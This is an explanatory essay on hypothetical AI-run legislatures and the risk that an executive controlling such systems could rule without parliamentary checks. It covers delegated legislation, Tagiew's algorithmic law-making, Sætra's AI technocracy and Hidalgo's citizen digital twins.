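# AI-run parliaments and the risk of authoritarian rule

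## What parliaments do and what it would mean to hand their work to AI

An automated legislature is a hypothetical law-making body in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft, choose and adopt laws without a vote by human members. No state is known to have one. In the most feared version, the only humans with authority over the AI systems are in the executive, which consists of the head of government or state, the ministers and the administration under them. Whoever led the executive could come to control both making and enforcing laws, and there would be no elected body that could refuse.

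Some parliaments now use AI to transcribe speeches, and a few have begun to use it on bills. Several quite different arrangements lie between these uses and a parliament run by AI, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a parliament is for.

### The work of a parliament

A parliament is a kind of legislature, the body that makes law, approves the budget and holds the government to account. Scholars traditionally credit parliaments with seven functions: representation, legislation, deliberation, scrutiny, budget setting, making and breaking governments, and the redress of grievances. Coghill (2017) reports interviews with 155 people who work in 15 national assemblies, some of whom had a shorter list in mind. *Parliament and Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (Beetham, 2006), a guide for the world organisation of national parliaments, lists largely the same functions as the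 scholars and adds ratifying treaties and approving constitutional change.

An ordinary bill, or proposed law, involves several of these functions at once. Members debate its purpose in public. A committee examines its clauses and hears witnesses, members propose amendments, and the chamber votes. Voters chose these members and can remove them, and between elections the members hear from constituents whom the bill would hurt. Members make compromises along the way, often ugly ones, and the losing side at least knows who beat it and can try again.

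Parliaments also do work that has little to do with bills. The government cannot lawfully tax or spend for long without the legislature's approval, which gives members power over every ministry. Members question ministers, and committees examine how officials have used their powers. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the chamber can also remove the government through a vote of no confidence. In a system like that of the United States, the president is elected separately, and the legislature cannot remove the president merely over policy.

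Drafting laws is a small part of parliaments' work, and many do little of it. According to Agora, an online portal on parliamentary work, some rely almost exclusively on the government to develop, draft and introduce laws. These parliaments can still amend or reject what the government proposes. In 2003 the Turkish parliament voted down its own majority government's proposal to let foreign troops use Turkish soil before the war in Iraq, and the parliament itself chose this vote for inclusion in Beetham's guide. Such refusals are rare, though, and according to the guide's preface, the executive dominates the agenda in many countries.

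### Law without a full vote

These arrangements rest on the separation of powers, which divides the state among a legislature that makes law, an executive that carries it out and a judiciary that decides disputes about it. Bulmer's *Presidential Legislative Powers* (2017) describes the classical American model, in which the president appoints the cabinet, commands the armed forces and issues regulations to implement laws, while a separately elected legislature makes the laws and approves the budget. Separating powers is meant to keep power from accumulating in one place. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional questions, says in *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) that democracy, human rights and the rule of law share the aim of preventing the "accumulation and arbitrary use of power". It adds that recent technology has unsettled one premise of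 the rule of law, that an individual human decision-maker can be held accountable for a decision.

No state fully separates the powers of government, and much binding law never goes to a full parliamentary vote. Brazil's constitution, for example, lets the president issue decrees with the force of law, called "provisional measures", in relevant and urgent cases. They lapse after 60 days unless Congress converts them into law. Bulmer reports that every Brazilian president since the return of democracy has routinely used this power for matters that were not emergencies. In Chile, if Congress has not passed the budget within 60 days of receiving it, the president's proposal takes effect.

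Delegated legislation, the more common route, consists of binding rules that the executive makes under powers a legislature has given it. Such rules make up most of Britain's general public law, according to *Delegated Legislation*, a guide from the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament. Parliament passes a "parent Act" that sets the policy and specifies who may fill in the detail, which ministers then do, usually through statutory instruments. Parliament delegates this work because it has neither the time nor the capacity to legislate on every technical matter.

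How closely Parliament examines an instrument depends on the procedure set by the parent Act. Under the affirmative procedure, the House of Commons, and usually the House of Lords, must debate and approve it. About two-thirds of instruments go through a version of the negative procedure, in which the minister signs the instrument into law and lays it before Parliament. It stands unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days, and the Commons may never debate it. With very few exceptions, Parliament cannot amend instruments. As of June 2022, it had rejected 16 since 1950, and the Commons had rejected none since 1979.

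Some parent Acts go further and contain a "Henry VIII power", which lets ministers amend or repeal Acts of Parliament. The Hansard Society points out that this may mean no more than updating the name of an office, so a Henry VIII power is not necessarily a broad one. Courts also offer some protection. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* explains that judges can quash delegated legislation because Parliament did not make it, whereas parliamentary sovereignty usually stops them from striking down an Act.

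An enabling act takes delegation much further by giving the executive broad power to make laws. Ministers can then write the framework of a law as well as fill in its details. The notorious example is Germany's act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Delegated legislation and enabling acts differ in degree, and the important factors are how tightly the legislature defines the power, how long the power lasts and whether the legislature can take it back.

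### A ladder of delegation

A parliament can also delegate more or less of its work to software. Suppose a dry country has one large river, which supplies a city, irrigates farms and turns the turbines of a dam. Its parliament is considering a River Bill, which will decide who must use less water in a drought and who pays for the losses.

At the lowest level, AI transcribes the committee's hearings and sorts 12,000 letters from the public by subject. Members read, argue and vote as before. The program already has some influence, since members may never see the letters from tenant farmers if it files them under "other", but a clerk could make the same mistake, and members still make every decision about water. Most parliaments that use AI use it at this level. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of 115 parliaments and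 chambers in which 29% used AI and 3% used it to draft bills and manage amendments.

At the next level, AI advises members. A member asks how the wheat harvest would change if farms lost a fifth of their water, and the system returns a forecast. It also flags that clause 9 contradicts an older law on irrigation. She can ask the ministry's hydrologists or the farmers' union the same question, and she can ignore any of the advice she gets.

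The system then drafts the bill. The committee instructs it that households should get water first, and it produces forty clauses. Because the instruction left gaps, the system makes many small decisions, such as whether a hotel counts as a household and whether a drought begins when the reservoir is half empty or later. These decisions matter to the people affected, but government lawyers have always made similar ones for parliaments that do not write their own bills. Members who read the draft can find these decisions and change them. A parliament that gets its bills from a machine is in roughly the same position as one that gets them from a ministry, except that only the latter can summon the minister and ask what he meant.

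On the next rung, AI chooses between drafts and a human approves the result. The system writes hundreds of versions of the River Bill, estimates the effects of each and proposes one. To rank them it needs objective weights, which set how much each outcome or group counts. Suppose draft A would cost the farms 90 million and the city 10 million, while draft B would cost the farms 50 million and the city 40 million. If all losses count equally, B is better, at 90 million against 100 million. If the city's losses count double, A scores 110 and B scores 130, so A is better and the farms bear most of the loss from the drought. The political question in the bill is whose loss counts for more, and whoever set the weights answered it before anyone was asked to approve the text.

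At this level, a parliament stops being the decision-maker, even though its members may still vote. A vote on a single finished text, with the rejected drafts out of sight, gives them little more than a veto. A lawyer might well place the threshold higher, where the vote disappears, since a chamber that can say no keeps the last word. But Britain's Parliament rejected only 16 statutory instruments in seven decades, which suggests that legislatures seldom use a veto of this kind. Many statutory instruments are technical and uncontroversial, so the figure overstates Parliament's passivity, but it still gives little ground for relying on a yes-or-no vote as a check. The chamber could become the decision-maker again if members debated and set the weights themselves, saw the alternatives and could amend the winning text. The machine would then be calculating on the chamber's instructions, which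 is closer to drafting.

The quality of the approval matters as well. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate on military robots. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself but a person can override it, and with a human out of the loop, nobody can override it. An affirmative vote on the River Bill would keep people in the loop. A rule like the negative procedure, under which the machine's choice becomes law unless somebody objects within 40 days, would only keep them on the loop. Danaher adds that some systems rely on factors too complex for people to understand, in which case even a human in the loop may struggle to challenge the output.

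At the highest level of delegation, AI adopts laws that nobody reviews. For example, the river rules would come into force at midnight, and the system would rewrite them in August when the reservoir fell. A farmer would learn of the change only when the pump stopped, and would find no debate to look up and no member who had voted for it.

### Tools, seats and chambers

The ladder describes what software does to a bill. Public argument tends to blur a separate matter, which is where the software sits.

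When a parliament uses AI, its members still hold all the seats and votes, and the software does jobs for them. Bar-Siman-Tov notes that the documented uses are purely assistive and mostly concern secondary tasks.

An AI that held a seat in parliament would be strange, but perhaps less dangerous than it sounds, since in a chamber of 200 the other 199 members could outvote it. The main problem would be representation. Voters can dismiss a member who betrays them, but it is unclear what dismissal would mean for a program or who would answer for its vote. An AI that only advises a member is less of a problem, because the member casts the vote and takes the blame. This is less true if most members consult the same system, because they may then vote the same way, and the chamber would no longer reflect the differences it exists to represent.

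Parliaments oversee the government as well as draft and vote on laws, and replacing them with AI could remove that oversight. Suppose that the software allocates a river's water fairly by its own criteria, but an official diverts some of it to a minister's estate. In a parliament, a member whose constituents went short could demand the papers and question the minister, and in a parliamentary system the affair could end in a vote that removes the government. A program built to produce laws would do none of this unless somebody designed it to and obliged the executive to obey. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a literature review, identifies two human roles in automated decision systems that democracy especially needs: taking responsibility for a decision and explaining it in terms that people can contest. It also reports the warning that the explanation can be a sham if the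 person giving it never understood how the system reached its result.

### Algocracy and executive aggrandisement

Writers often use the word algocracy, meaning rule by algorithms, for software taking public decisions that people used to take. The River Bill reaches that point when the machine makes the choice. Danaher's definition is broader and covers any system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so constrain what people in the system can do. That could include the sorting of letters on the lowest rung. He takes the idea from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who contrasted algocracy with markets, where prices constrain people, and with bureaucracies, where rules do. Danaher means the term neutrally, so an algocracy can serve a democratic government or a dictator. He excludes computers that seize power for their own ends.

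*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) uses the term "executive aggrandisement" for the process in which elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one. With or without computers, they can do this through legal channels such as referendums, friendly courts and their own majorities in the legislature, so that each change looks like the will of the voters. The legislature itself may be one of the checks they remove. In Ecuador, 82% of voters endorsed President Rafael Correa's plan for a constitutional assembly. Correa then persuaded the elected assembly to force the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its legislative functions.

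A government could move law-making to software in the same way. It might begin with a drafting tool that everyone finds useful and later add a ranking system to save time. A law could then let the top-ranked draft take effect if no one objects within 40 days. Each step could win a majority, and the elected executive would stay in office throughout, which is part of how Bermeo distinguishes aggrandisement from a coup.

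## The scenario of an automated legislature under a human executive

To automate law-making, a government would need a program that could find laws as well as word them. *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (Tagiew, 2020), a preprint, describes how such a program might work. Tagiew expects that "weak AI", programs that each handle one kind of task, could soon automate the legislature and the judiciary completely. He argues that fully automating the executive would take artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual work that people do. If he is right, a state that automated everything it could would reach the feared scenario, in which machines make and apply the laws while people still run the executive.

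Tagiew never draws this conclusion. He offers a feasibility study and leaves out government by AGI, which he calls highly controversial. He was writing in 2020, when arsonists had attacked 5G masts and a conspiracy theory about microchip implants was spreading, and he wanted open research to replace superstition about rule by machines. He cites a 2019 poll in which only 25% of Europeans favoured letting algorithms run their countries, and he concludes that most people oppose the change. IE University's *AI to draft legislation* reports a 2021 survey in which 51% supported replacing parliamentarians with algorithms. Because the questions differed, the figures don't show that support doubled, but they do make his conclusion about majority opposition less certain.

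### Laws that apply themselves

Tagiew views an organisation as a complex of contracts, and the state as one too, as Rousseau did. Governing then means writing good contracts and enforcing them. A smart contract is one that a machine enforces. His simplest example is a vending machine, which releases the goods when a coin is inserted, so neither side needs a judge. He counts laws among smart contracts. Under a tax law of this kind, a machine would collect the tax, and rules on crime or on the state's own duties would also take effect without an official.

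Software that both stores and applies the law leaves courts little to do, so weak AI could take over the judiciary's work. In his account, the executive stays human because it has to react to unforeseen events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. But self-executing laws would also take over much of the executive's routine work, leaving the people in government mostly to handle emergencies. This is worrying because constitutions give executives the most freedom to act alone in emergencies.

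Losing human judges would matter as much as losing members of parliament. An automated court would apply any rule it was given, regardless of how a minister had made it, unless the system included a way to challenge the rule.

### How the software would search for a law

Tagiew treats law-making as mechanism design, which starts with a desired behaviour and looks for rules that would produce it. Game theory usually works in the opposite direction, from the rules of a game to the behaviour of its players. Tagiew takes the aims as given and has the software search through possible rules, for instance by genetic programming, which varies and recombines candidate programs and keeps those that score well. To score a rule, the software has to predict its effects.

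To predict the consequences of a rule, the software first checks whether the literature or some other legitimate record already contains them. If not, it builds a mathematical model of people's incentives to guide an analysis of data. Records of how people behaved under the same rule or a similar one are ideal, even if they are noisy, and data from economic experiments can fill in where such records are missing. If no useful data exist, somebody has to run an experiment in a laboratory or in the field. If the analysis still yields no prediction, the software simulates the rule on artificial agents that imitate human behaviour. Tagiew holds that none of these steps requires AGI.

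One of Tagiew's examples is German rental law. A landlord can go to court once a tenant owes two months' rent, but the eviction often takes more than a year, and the landlord bears the cost. Big landlords can afford this, but small ones often can't, and insurers cover only tenants with a clear income and a good credit score. Small landlords therefore turn away young workers with weak credit, who then struggle to move to where the jobs are, and big landlords can charge higher rents. Quicker evictions might bring small landlords back, but they would also put bankrupt tenants on the street sooner, and Tagiew points out that homelessness often does irreversible damage. He suggests that algorithmic legislation could keep adjusting the rules to the state of the economy and might add compulsory insurance against lost rent.

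Under Tagiew's procedure, the software would look for studies of eviction delays, then analyse court records and rents, then perhaps try a shorter delay in one city. Suppose it reliably forecast that cutting the delay to six months would put 10,000 more flats on the market and make 400 more households homeless. Court records and experiments could not show whether that was a good trade, so the software would have to get the answer from the aims that Tagiew takes as given.

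Researchers have since tested parts of this procedure on a small scale. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a game in which four players put coins into a common fund, the fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided the proceeds. They trained neural networks to play and vote like the people they had observed. An AI system then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. Real players afterwards compared this rule with three standard ones. About two-thirds preferred it to an equal split, 61% to a rule that paid each player in proportion to their contribution, and 54.5% to one that paid by the share of their own coins they had contributed.

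*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to law-making. It gave a language model short biographies of up to 100 imaginary workers, among them an entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, and had the model decide how many hours each would work. The same model acted as a planner, proposing income tax rates and revising them based on the workers' responses. When each "tax year" was long enough for the workers to adapt, the planner reached about 90% of the best attainable score. The researchers matched the workers' skills to American census data, but the language model generated their reactions to tax, and real taxpayers may well react differently. The experiment makes Tagiew's search look feasible, but it gives much less reason to trust the forecasts for a country.

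### Who supplies the aims

Tagiew writes that algorithms have no preferences or goals unless human engineers introduce them. In a dictatorship run with algorithms, the preferences would come from the dictator, and in an idealised democracy run with them, they would come from the people. He then sets the matter aside because the algorithms can be studied without predicting who will control them. That is reasonable for an engineer, since the search runs the same way in both cases. It also means that a dictator would not need special software, since a program used in a democracy could work just as well for him once he had replaced its goals.

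The aims affect private life too. Tagiew wants the system to block harmful contracts, meaning those that undermine the given preferences, even when everyone involved joined voluntarily. He has in mind faulty code and bogus reputation systems. If the preferences were a dictator's, an agreement among readers to fund an independent newspaper could count as harmful in the same sense.

The software's aims can determine which law it chooses. Suppose 60% of a country's people support the government, 40% oppose it, and the software is choosing between two laws. Law A would raise each supporter's welfare by 12 points and lower each opponent's by 20. Law B would raise everyone's by 4. The software multiplies each group's gain or loss by the weight its objective gives that group, then adds the results.

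If the weights follow population, 0.6 for supporters and 0.4 for opponents, law A scores 7.2 minus 8, or -0.8, and law B wins with a score of 4. If the executive sets the supporters' weight at 0.8, leaving 0.2 for opponents, law A scores 9.6 minus 4, or 5.6. Law B still scores 4, so the software selects law A, which hurts the opposition.

If *w* is the supporters' weight and 1 − *w* the opponents', law A scores 12*w* − 20(1 − *w*), or 32*w* − 20. Law B scores 4 for any *w* because both groups gain equally. The two laws tie when *w* is 0.75, and law A wins above that. Since supporters make up 60% of the population, a weight of 0.75 counts each of them twice as much as each opponent.

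The double weight changes none of the software's forecasts, so an auditor who tested them against events would find them correct, and the opponents would lose their 20 points as predicted. An unequal weight would not look suspicious in itself either, because such weights are a normal tool in the economics of taxation. Karten and colleagues divided each worker's welfare by that worker's income, so somebody earning 20,000 counted five times as much as somebody earning 100,000. An executive could present a double weight for its supporters as a weight for the "strategic industries" or "border regions" where they worked or lived, and a factor of two would seem modest by comparison.

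A government with an automated legislature could pass law A by changing a number in the software. Elected governments with a majority in parliament also favour their own voters, but to pass the same law, such a government would have to put it before a chamber, where opposition members could read out what 40% of the country stood to lose, and keep its own members united through the vote.

Opponents would not necessarily be protected if the people set the system's aims, either. Koster and colleagues had their system maximise votes. If everyone in the example voted for the law that benefited them more, law A would beat law B by 60 to 40. In one version of the experiment, they trained the system on imaginary players who cared only about their own winnings. The resulting rule paid mainly the three poorer players and neglected the rich one, who soon stopped contributing. The whole group ended up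 worse off than under the rule trained on human behaviour. The rich player could at least withhold coins that the others needed, but a political minority may have no comparable leverage. This is one reason why democracies protect some rights from majorities.

### Which way power would shift

Tagiew concludes that there are no clear signs that algocracy would shift power towards an even smaller elite or towards the populace. He doubts that ordinary citizens have much to lose, citing research by the political scientists Gilens and Page. They found that the policies adopted in the United States closely tracked the preferences of economic elites and had no significant correlation with those of ordinary citizens. He suggests that engineers might replace the economic elites, take orders from them, or merge with them.

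Tagiew is also undecided about whether democracies or dictatorships would gain. The historian Harari has argued that democracies did better in the late twentieth century because they processed information better, and that dictatorships with central algorithms may overtake them. Tagiew replies that a dictatorship might have only one faction of engineers, who could lose their technological edge over time without rivals at home.

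Tagiew's agnosticism is fair as a forecast for the whole world, but less convincing for a country whose ruler already sets the aims, because the laws in his own description of algorithmic dictatorship would follow the ruler's preferences. Automating the legislature would change the most where parliament can still refuse the ruler, and might change little where it approves whatever it is sent. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues for using AI to empower individual people instead of automating the decisions of a central authority. By that standard, Tagiew's design is dangerous even under a well-meaning ruler, since one set of aims governs every law the system finds.

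Tagiew does describe one device that would keep power spread out, sortition (the choice of officials by lot, as in ancient Athens), although he doesn't connect it to the source of the aims. He calculates that if 50,000 people in a population of a million wanted a dictatorship, the chance that they would win at least half the seats in a random parliament of 22 is about two in a billion. Such a chamber could set the weights and leave the calculations to the software. But the arithmetic assumes an honest draw, and Tagiew would have algorithms do the drawing, so whoever controlled the algorithm could fill the chamber with supporters.

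### Whether prediction amounts to choosing

Tagiew describes the automation of the legislature as a data-driven process of mechanism design based on simulation. On that description, a system that could predict the effects of every rule would have done the legislature's work. This is true if the aims of legislation already settle how much of one good to give up for another in every possible case, because the best law then follows from the forecasts without any further decisions.

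Prediction settles some political disputes. A tenants' group and a landlords' group might both want more flats for young workers and disagree only about whether quicker evictions would provide them. A good forecast could end that argument, and it may be able to settle many disputes over technical legislation. Other disputes would remain even with a perfect forecast. Two members could agree that quicker evictions would provide 10,000 flats and leave 400 households homeless, and still vote on opposite sides.

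It is hard to see where a complete set of aims for an automated legislature would come from, and some critics doubt that politics can be optimised at all. Members of a parliament seldom arrive knowing how many evictions they would accept for a given number of new flats. They work this out, if they do so at all, when they have to decide on a particular bill and have heard from people on both sides, and they may change their minds when the next bill makes them see what they have agreed to. An automated legislature would need these trade-offs settled in advance. Whoever settled them would be deciding thousands of future laws at once, and so would have more power than a member who votes on one bill at a time.

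Forecasts also depend on choices about what to assume. Koster and colleagues had people compare a rule designed for human-like players with one designed for purely self-interested players, and 57% preferred the rule for human-like players. Both rules were designed to win votes in the same game, and they differed only in the assumption about how people behave. An executive could manipulate such assumptions too. It could have the software assume, say, that bankrupt tenants always find a relative to stay with, so that quicker evictions appeared to harm nobody. But the shelters would then fill up, which could expose the assumption as false. A ruler who wanted to favour his own side without being caught in an error would do better to change the weights, because they make no predictions that events could disprove.

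Predictions can be used to choose a law only after somebody has made the political choice and written it into the aims. If Tagiew's procedure works, software could automate the search for laws. Somebody would still have to do the rest of the legislature's job, and if the executive holds the only human offices, that would probably be the executive.

### The line between narrow and general AI

When Tagiew wrote, AI could naturally be sorted into programs built for one task and a general intelligence that did not exist. The system that Koster and colleagues trained fits his idea of weak AI, since it only divided coins in one game. Karten and colleagues used a small general-purpose language model for both the planner and the workers, and they described the tax problem to it in ordinary words without training it for the task. That model is neither a single-purpose program nor AGI. AI agents, which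 carry out a task over many steps with tools and little human direction, are even harder to classify. By late 2026 they can do long and varied work, and the same agent may search a database and then write a report on it.

The range of work the executive does weakens the claim that only AGI could take it over. That work runs from checking tax returns to deciding whether to close schools in a pandemic, and Tagiew himself notes that tax offices have used rule-based software for decades. In an interview with Executive Functions, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the AI of the next three to five years, well short of AGI, could massively increase an American president's control over the executive branch. LawAI describes one way this might happen, in which AI acts as the president's proxy across the administration and applies presidential preferences directly to its decisions. In *Executive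 Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to reach the federal workforce sooner or later. These are lawyers' predictions about technology, and AI may spread through ministries more slowly than they think. Even so, the predictions make it hard to assume that an automated legislature would work under an executive staffed by people.

Tagiew can reply that he reserved only the *full* automation of the executive for AGI. The reply is sound, since handling an unprecedented crisis is harder than processing claims. But it casts doubt on his claim about the legislature. The pandemic required new laws as well as quick decisions, and a legislature has to deal with situations that the literature, data and earlier experiments don't cover. If coping with the unforeseen takes general intelligence, fully automating the legislature should take it too. A search for good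 rules also would not replace a parliament's oversight of ministers.

The technical asymmetry between the branches therefore looks weak, but the scenario doesn't depend on it. A head of government who could automate both branches would have an obvious reason to automate the legislature and keep his own office, since the legislature can refuse him. If the top of the executive stays human, it will more likely be because its occupant wants to stay than because no machine could do the work. The human part of the executive might then be much smaller than Tagiew imagined, perhaps a leader and a few advisers, with software doing the work below them.

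### Two parliaments in 2040

Parliamentarians have begun to discuss futures of this kind. Parliamentary AI Futures' *2040 Scenarios for Discussion* sets out five, labelled as AI-generated and illustrative. They are prompts for debate and carry little weight as forecasts. Members of parliament and officials discussed them in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, at a conference that the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, held with three partners. The organisers' outline for the session, *The future of parliaments*, includes the question of how far parliaments should trust AI with representation, law-making and oversight.

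In "The Data-Driven Legislature", AI makes parliament highly efficient. It processes vast amounts of information, generates complex, optimised legislation and identifies problems across the system, and society prospers. This comes close to Tagiew's procedure, except that the AI operates inside parliament. Much would again depend on whether members set the weights themselves. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), participants saw a risk that such a parliament would drift away from deliberation and representation.

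In the scenario "The Shadowed Legislature", subtitled "The Executive's Command Center", parliaments fail to innovate, and an executive equipped with AI makes and implements policy so quickly that it marginalizes legislative oversight and public participation. The legislature itself is not automated, and its members may still meet and vote, but they are too slow to shape policy.

The feared scenario combines the machinery of the Data-Driven Legislature with the ownership of the Command Center. A state could reach it in two ways. Parliament might build the system and later lose control of the weights to the government. Or the government might build it for its ministries, and parliament, unable to keep up, might leave more and more law to delegated powers. The second route seems easier because it requires no constitutional change and few people would notice exactly when parliament gave way.

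Some of the conditions for this scenario already exist. The Kenyan delegation reported that executives and private companies often have greater technical capacity than legislatures. The University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance* warns that legislatures in developing countries may lack the money, expertise and infrastructure to oversee their governments' use of AI. The IPU's *From vision to action* (2026) describes a poll at the Kuala Lumpur conference in which no participant rated their parliament's practice as advanced, and most said their parliaments were still using AI informally, experimenting with basic tools or running pilots.

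A parliament with many AI tools of its own could still fall behind its government. Vigano and Gambacciani (2026), in *Can AI Strengthen Democracy?*, apply the scenarios to Italy and conclude that its parliament cannot be a shadowed one, because it has developed one of the highest numbers of AI tools of any parliament so far. They place it closer to a third scenario, "The Augmented Assembly", in which AI assists members and human judgement stays central. The rules they describe support this, since officials or politicians must review what the software produces and elected members take the final decisions. The number of tools is weaker evidence, because a chamber may have excellent software for comparing amendments and still be unable to check a forecast from the finance ministry. Ruling out a shadowed legislature would require knowing what the Italian government's own systems can do and whether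 parliament can examine them.

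## Arguments for and against letting AI make law

The best-known proposals for having AI do the work of a legislature are meant to improve laws or widen democracy, and they leave ultimate power with citizens. A ruler who took over one of these systems would be abusing it. The proposals therefore need to be judged on how easily a central executive could capture such a system, as well as on whether it would improve on existing parliaments.

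### A technocracy with human goals

Technocracy is rule by technical experts. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether AI could take the experts' place. He argues from three premises. First, a society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics. Second, it should adopt the policies that serve those values best. Third, in some areas, including engineering and economic management, AI is better than people at finding such policies. If all three hold, he argues, AI should have the power to discover policies and put them into effect. Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 could do this. He assumed the third premise to examine what else might be wrong with the idea.

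To set aside errors and bias, he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and limits, and it returns decisions. It clearly outperforms human experts in rigorous tests and has no known major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. If a parliament refused to use the box when it could have halved the deaths in an epidemic, members would have to explain to the bereaved why holding their own debate was worth the additional deaths.

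One objection is that people need to take part in politics and won't accept a government that excludes them. Sætra replies that most citizens take little part now, since representatives and officials already make policy. If machines dealt with technical policy, public debate could focus on values, which more people can follow than the details of a tax schedule. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for transporting food donations. The service became more efficient, and people saw its results as fairer. This is encouraging, but everyone involved in a food charity wants the food to arrive, while the people affected by a tax law have no such shared aim.

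Sætra also rejects the objection that computers should never make decisions affecting people's wellbeing, because that rule would forbid even brake assistance in cars. He adds that if machines cannot be moral, they cannot be immoral either, and that some people would prefer this to politicians corrupted by power. This is an advantage if the worry is a member of parliament who sells his vote, but not if a corrupt person sets the machine's goals.

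In Sætra's design, humans keep the final power because they decide what a good society is. They might decide this through a representative democracy with a narrower scope or through new forms of direct participation. A human council would direct and supervise the AI, and people could intervene if it failed or if they wanted to reduce its role.

The council is the weak point. Agreed values do not determine the objective weights, so somebody, presumably the council, would have to turn those values into numbers. Sætra calls the council democratic but doesn't specify its size or who would appoint it. If the head of government appointed it, this technocracy would become the feared authoritarian rule without any change to the software.

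Sætra sees part of the danger. He accepts that putting AI in power also, in a sense, empowers its makers, most of whom have clear profit goals. Any governing AI that humans built would therefore need robust supervision. He also warns of "AI creep", in which AI spreads from one area of government to the next without anyone deciding that it should. In the Pondering AI interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that technocracy and democracy always coexist, but that we should be wary of trying to "go all out". The University of Oslo reports his view that democracy may need new and stronger defences if we value human involvement in politics.

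### A digital twin for every citizen

In *Augmented Democracy*, the physicist César Hidalgo argues that people already have the means to vote directly but lack the time and attention, and that software could supply the attention. When Madrid let its millions of residents decide how to spend about €30 million of public money in one round, only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean project has put senate bills to the public online for more than a decade, but each gets only a few thousand votes.

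He proposes a digital twin, a program that predicts how one person would vote. Its owner answers questions, may share reading habits or purchases, and corrects the twin when it gets a vote wrong. The twin predicts the owner's vote from this information and the text of the bill. Owners choose the prediction method from an open marketplace and can switch at any time.

Hidalgo wants unofficial, non-binding trials and denies that he wants to replace existing democracy. He describes the design as a dial. If every twin copied the local representative, the outcome would be the same as it is now, and a country could then gradually pass more decisions to the twins. In a more radical, binding version, a bot for each citizen would vote on every bill, with its owner stepping in on chosen matters, so that "one person, one bot" replaced "one person, one vote". The elected parliament would keep the final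 power in Hidalgo's trials, whereas the binding version would pass it to the citizens, provided that the bots voted as their owners would.

Early tests suggest that language models can predict people's policy choices most of the time. For *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from a website that showed 267 volunteers pairs of policies from the candidates' programmes during Brazil's 2022 presidential election and asked which they preferred. He trained six language models on half of the volunteers and had the models predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 77% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The models also usually beat a rule which assumed that left-wing voters always wanted Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always wanted Bolsonaro's.

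These were hardly twins, though, because the models had only basic details about each person in the second half, such as age, education, region and political leaning, and predicted what somebody like that would choose. A twin that also used its owner's corrections might do better, as might newer models. Hidalgo co-wrote the study, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), so it isn't an independent test of his idea.

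Whether 77% accuracy is good enough depends on whose votes the twins get wrong. Suppose 55% of citizens support a bill. If every twin has a 77% chance of being right, the expected share of yes votes is 0.55 × 0.77 + 0.45 × 0.23, or 52.7%, and the bill still passes. If the twins are right for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents, the share is 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.20, or 47.5%, and the bill fails although most citizens support it. In the Brazilian data, all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. A government could exploit such a gap, without forging any votes, by leaving its opponents' twins slightly less accurate.

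The models did better at describing the volunteers as a group. Gudiño-Rosero compared how often each policy won among a small sample with how often it won among all 267 volunteers. A random 5% of the volunteers accounted for about 30% of the variation between policies, and adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. He takes this as a reason to collect less personal data, since a rough description of people may be enough to estimate what the public wants. The same result could also tempt a government to estimate public opinion instead of asking the public.

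To guard against capture, Hidalgo would build a protocol like email instead of a platform like Facebook. Nobody controls every email server. Likewise, citizens would store their data at home or with a provider they chose, and developers would send their algorithms to the data for training. This could protect a voluntary experiment quite well. Binding votes would need a more centralised system, because some authority would have to register the twins, count their votes and decide which bills to put to them. Hidalgo would begin with bills that professional politicians introduce, so a government that controlled the parliamentary agenda would also control what the twins voted on.

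The philosopher Ted Lechterman (2025), in *Could AI replace politicians?*, calls the experts who design the algorithms the "de facto kingmakers". He argues that voters would probably have to authorise these experts, which might only replace one form of representation with another. Gudiño-Rosero warns that citizens who trust their twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting for, and that an authoritarian government could use the same infrastructure to monitor or control them. He considers every type of language-model developer vulnerable to capture. Falcon, one of the six models he tested, depended directly on support from the government of Abu Dhabi.

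A more centralised design would be even easier to take over. In the "data democracy" that the writer Jamie Susskind imagines, one system would work out what the public wants from people's travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates. Whoever ran the system would have a file on every citizen. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, objects that such records may reveal people's vices more than their values. Someone who scrolls through bad news late at night, for example, doesn't necessarily want more of it.

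### Whether political questions have a best answer

Sætra's box is useful only if political questions have right answers. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, the philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) argues that they have no single best answer for a cleverer machine to find. He criticises the assumption, shared by enthusiasts and alarmists, that better data or more powerful computers could one day let AI run politics. A state could still entrust its politics to AI, but the AI would do the work less effectively or with less legitimacy. According to UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, a later book of his challenges the promise of a "democracy of recommendations" that would govern better than elections and public debate.

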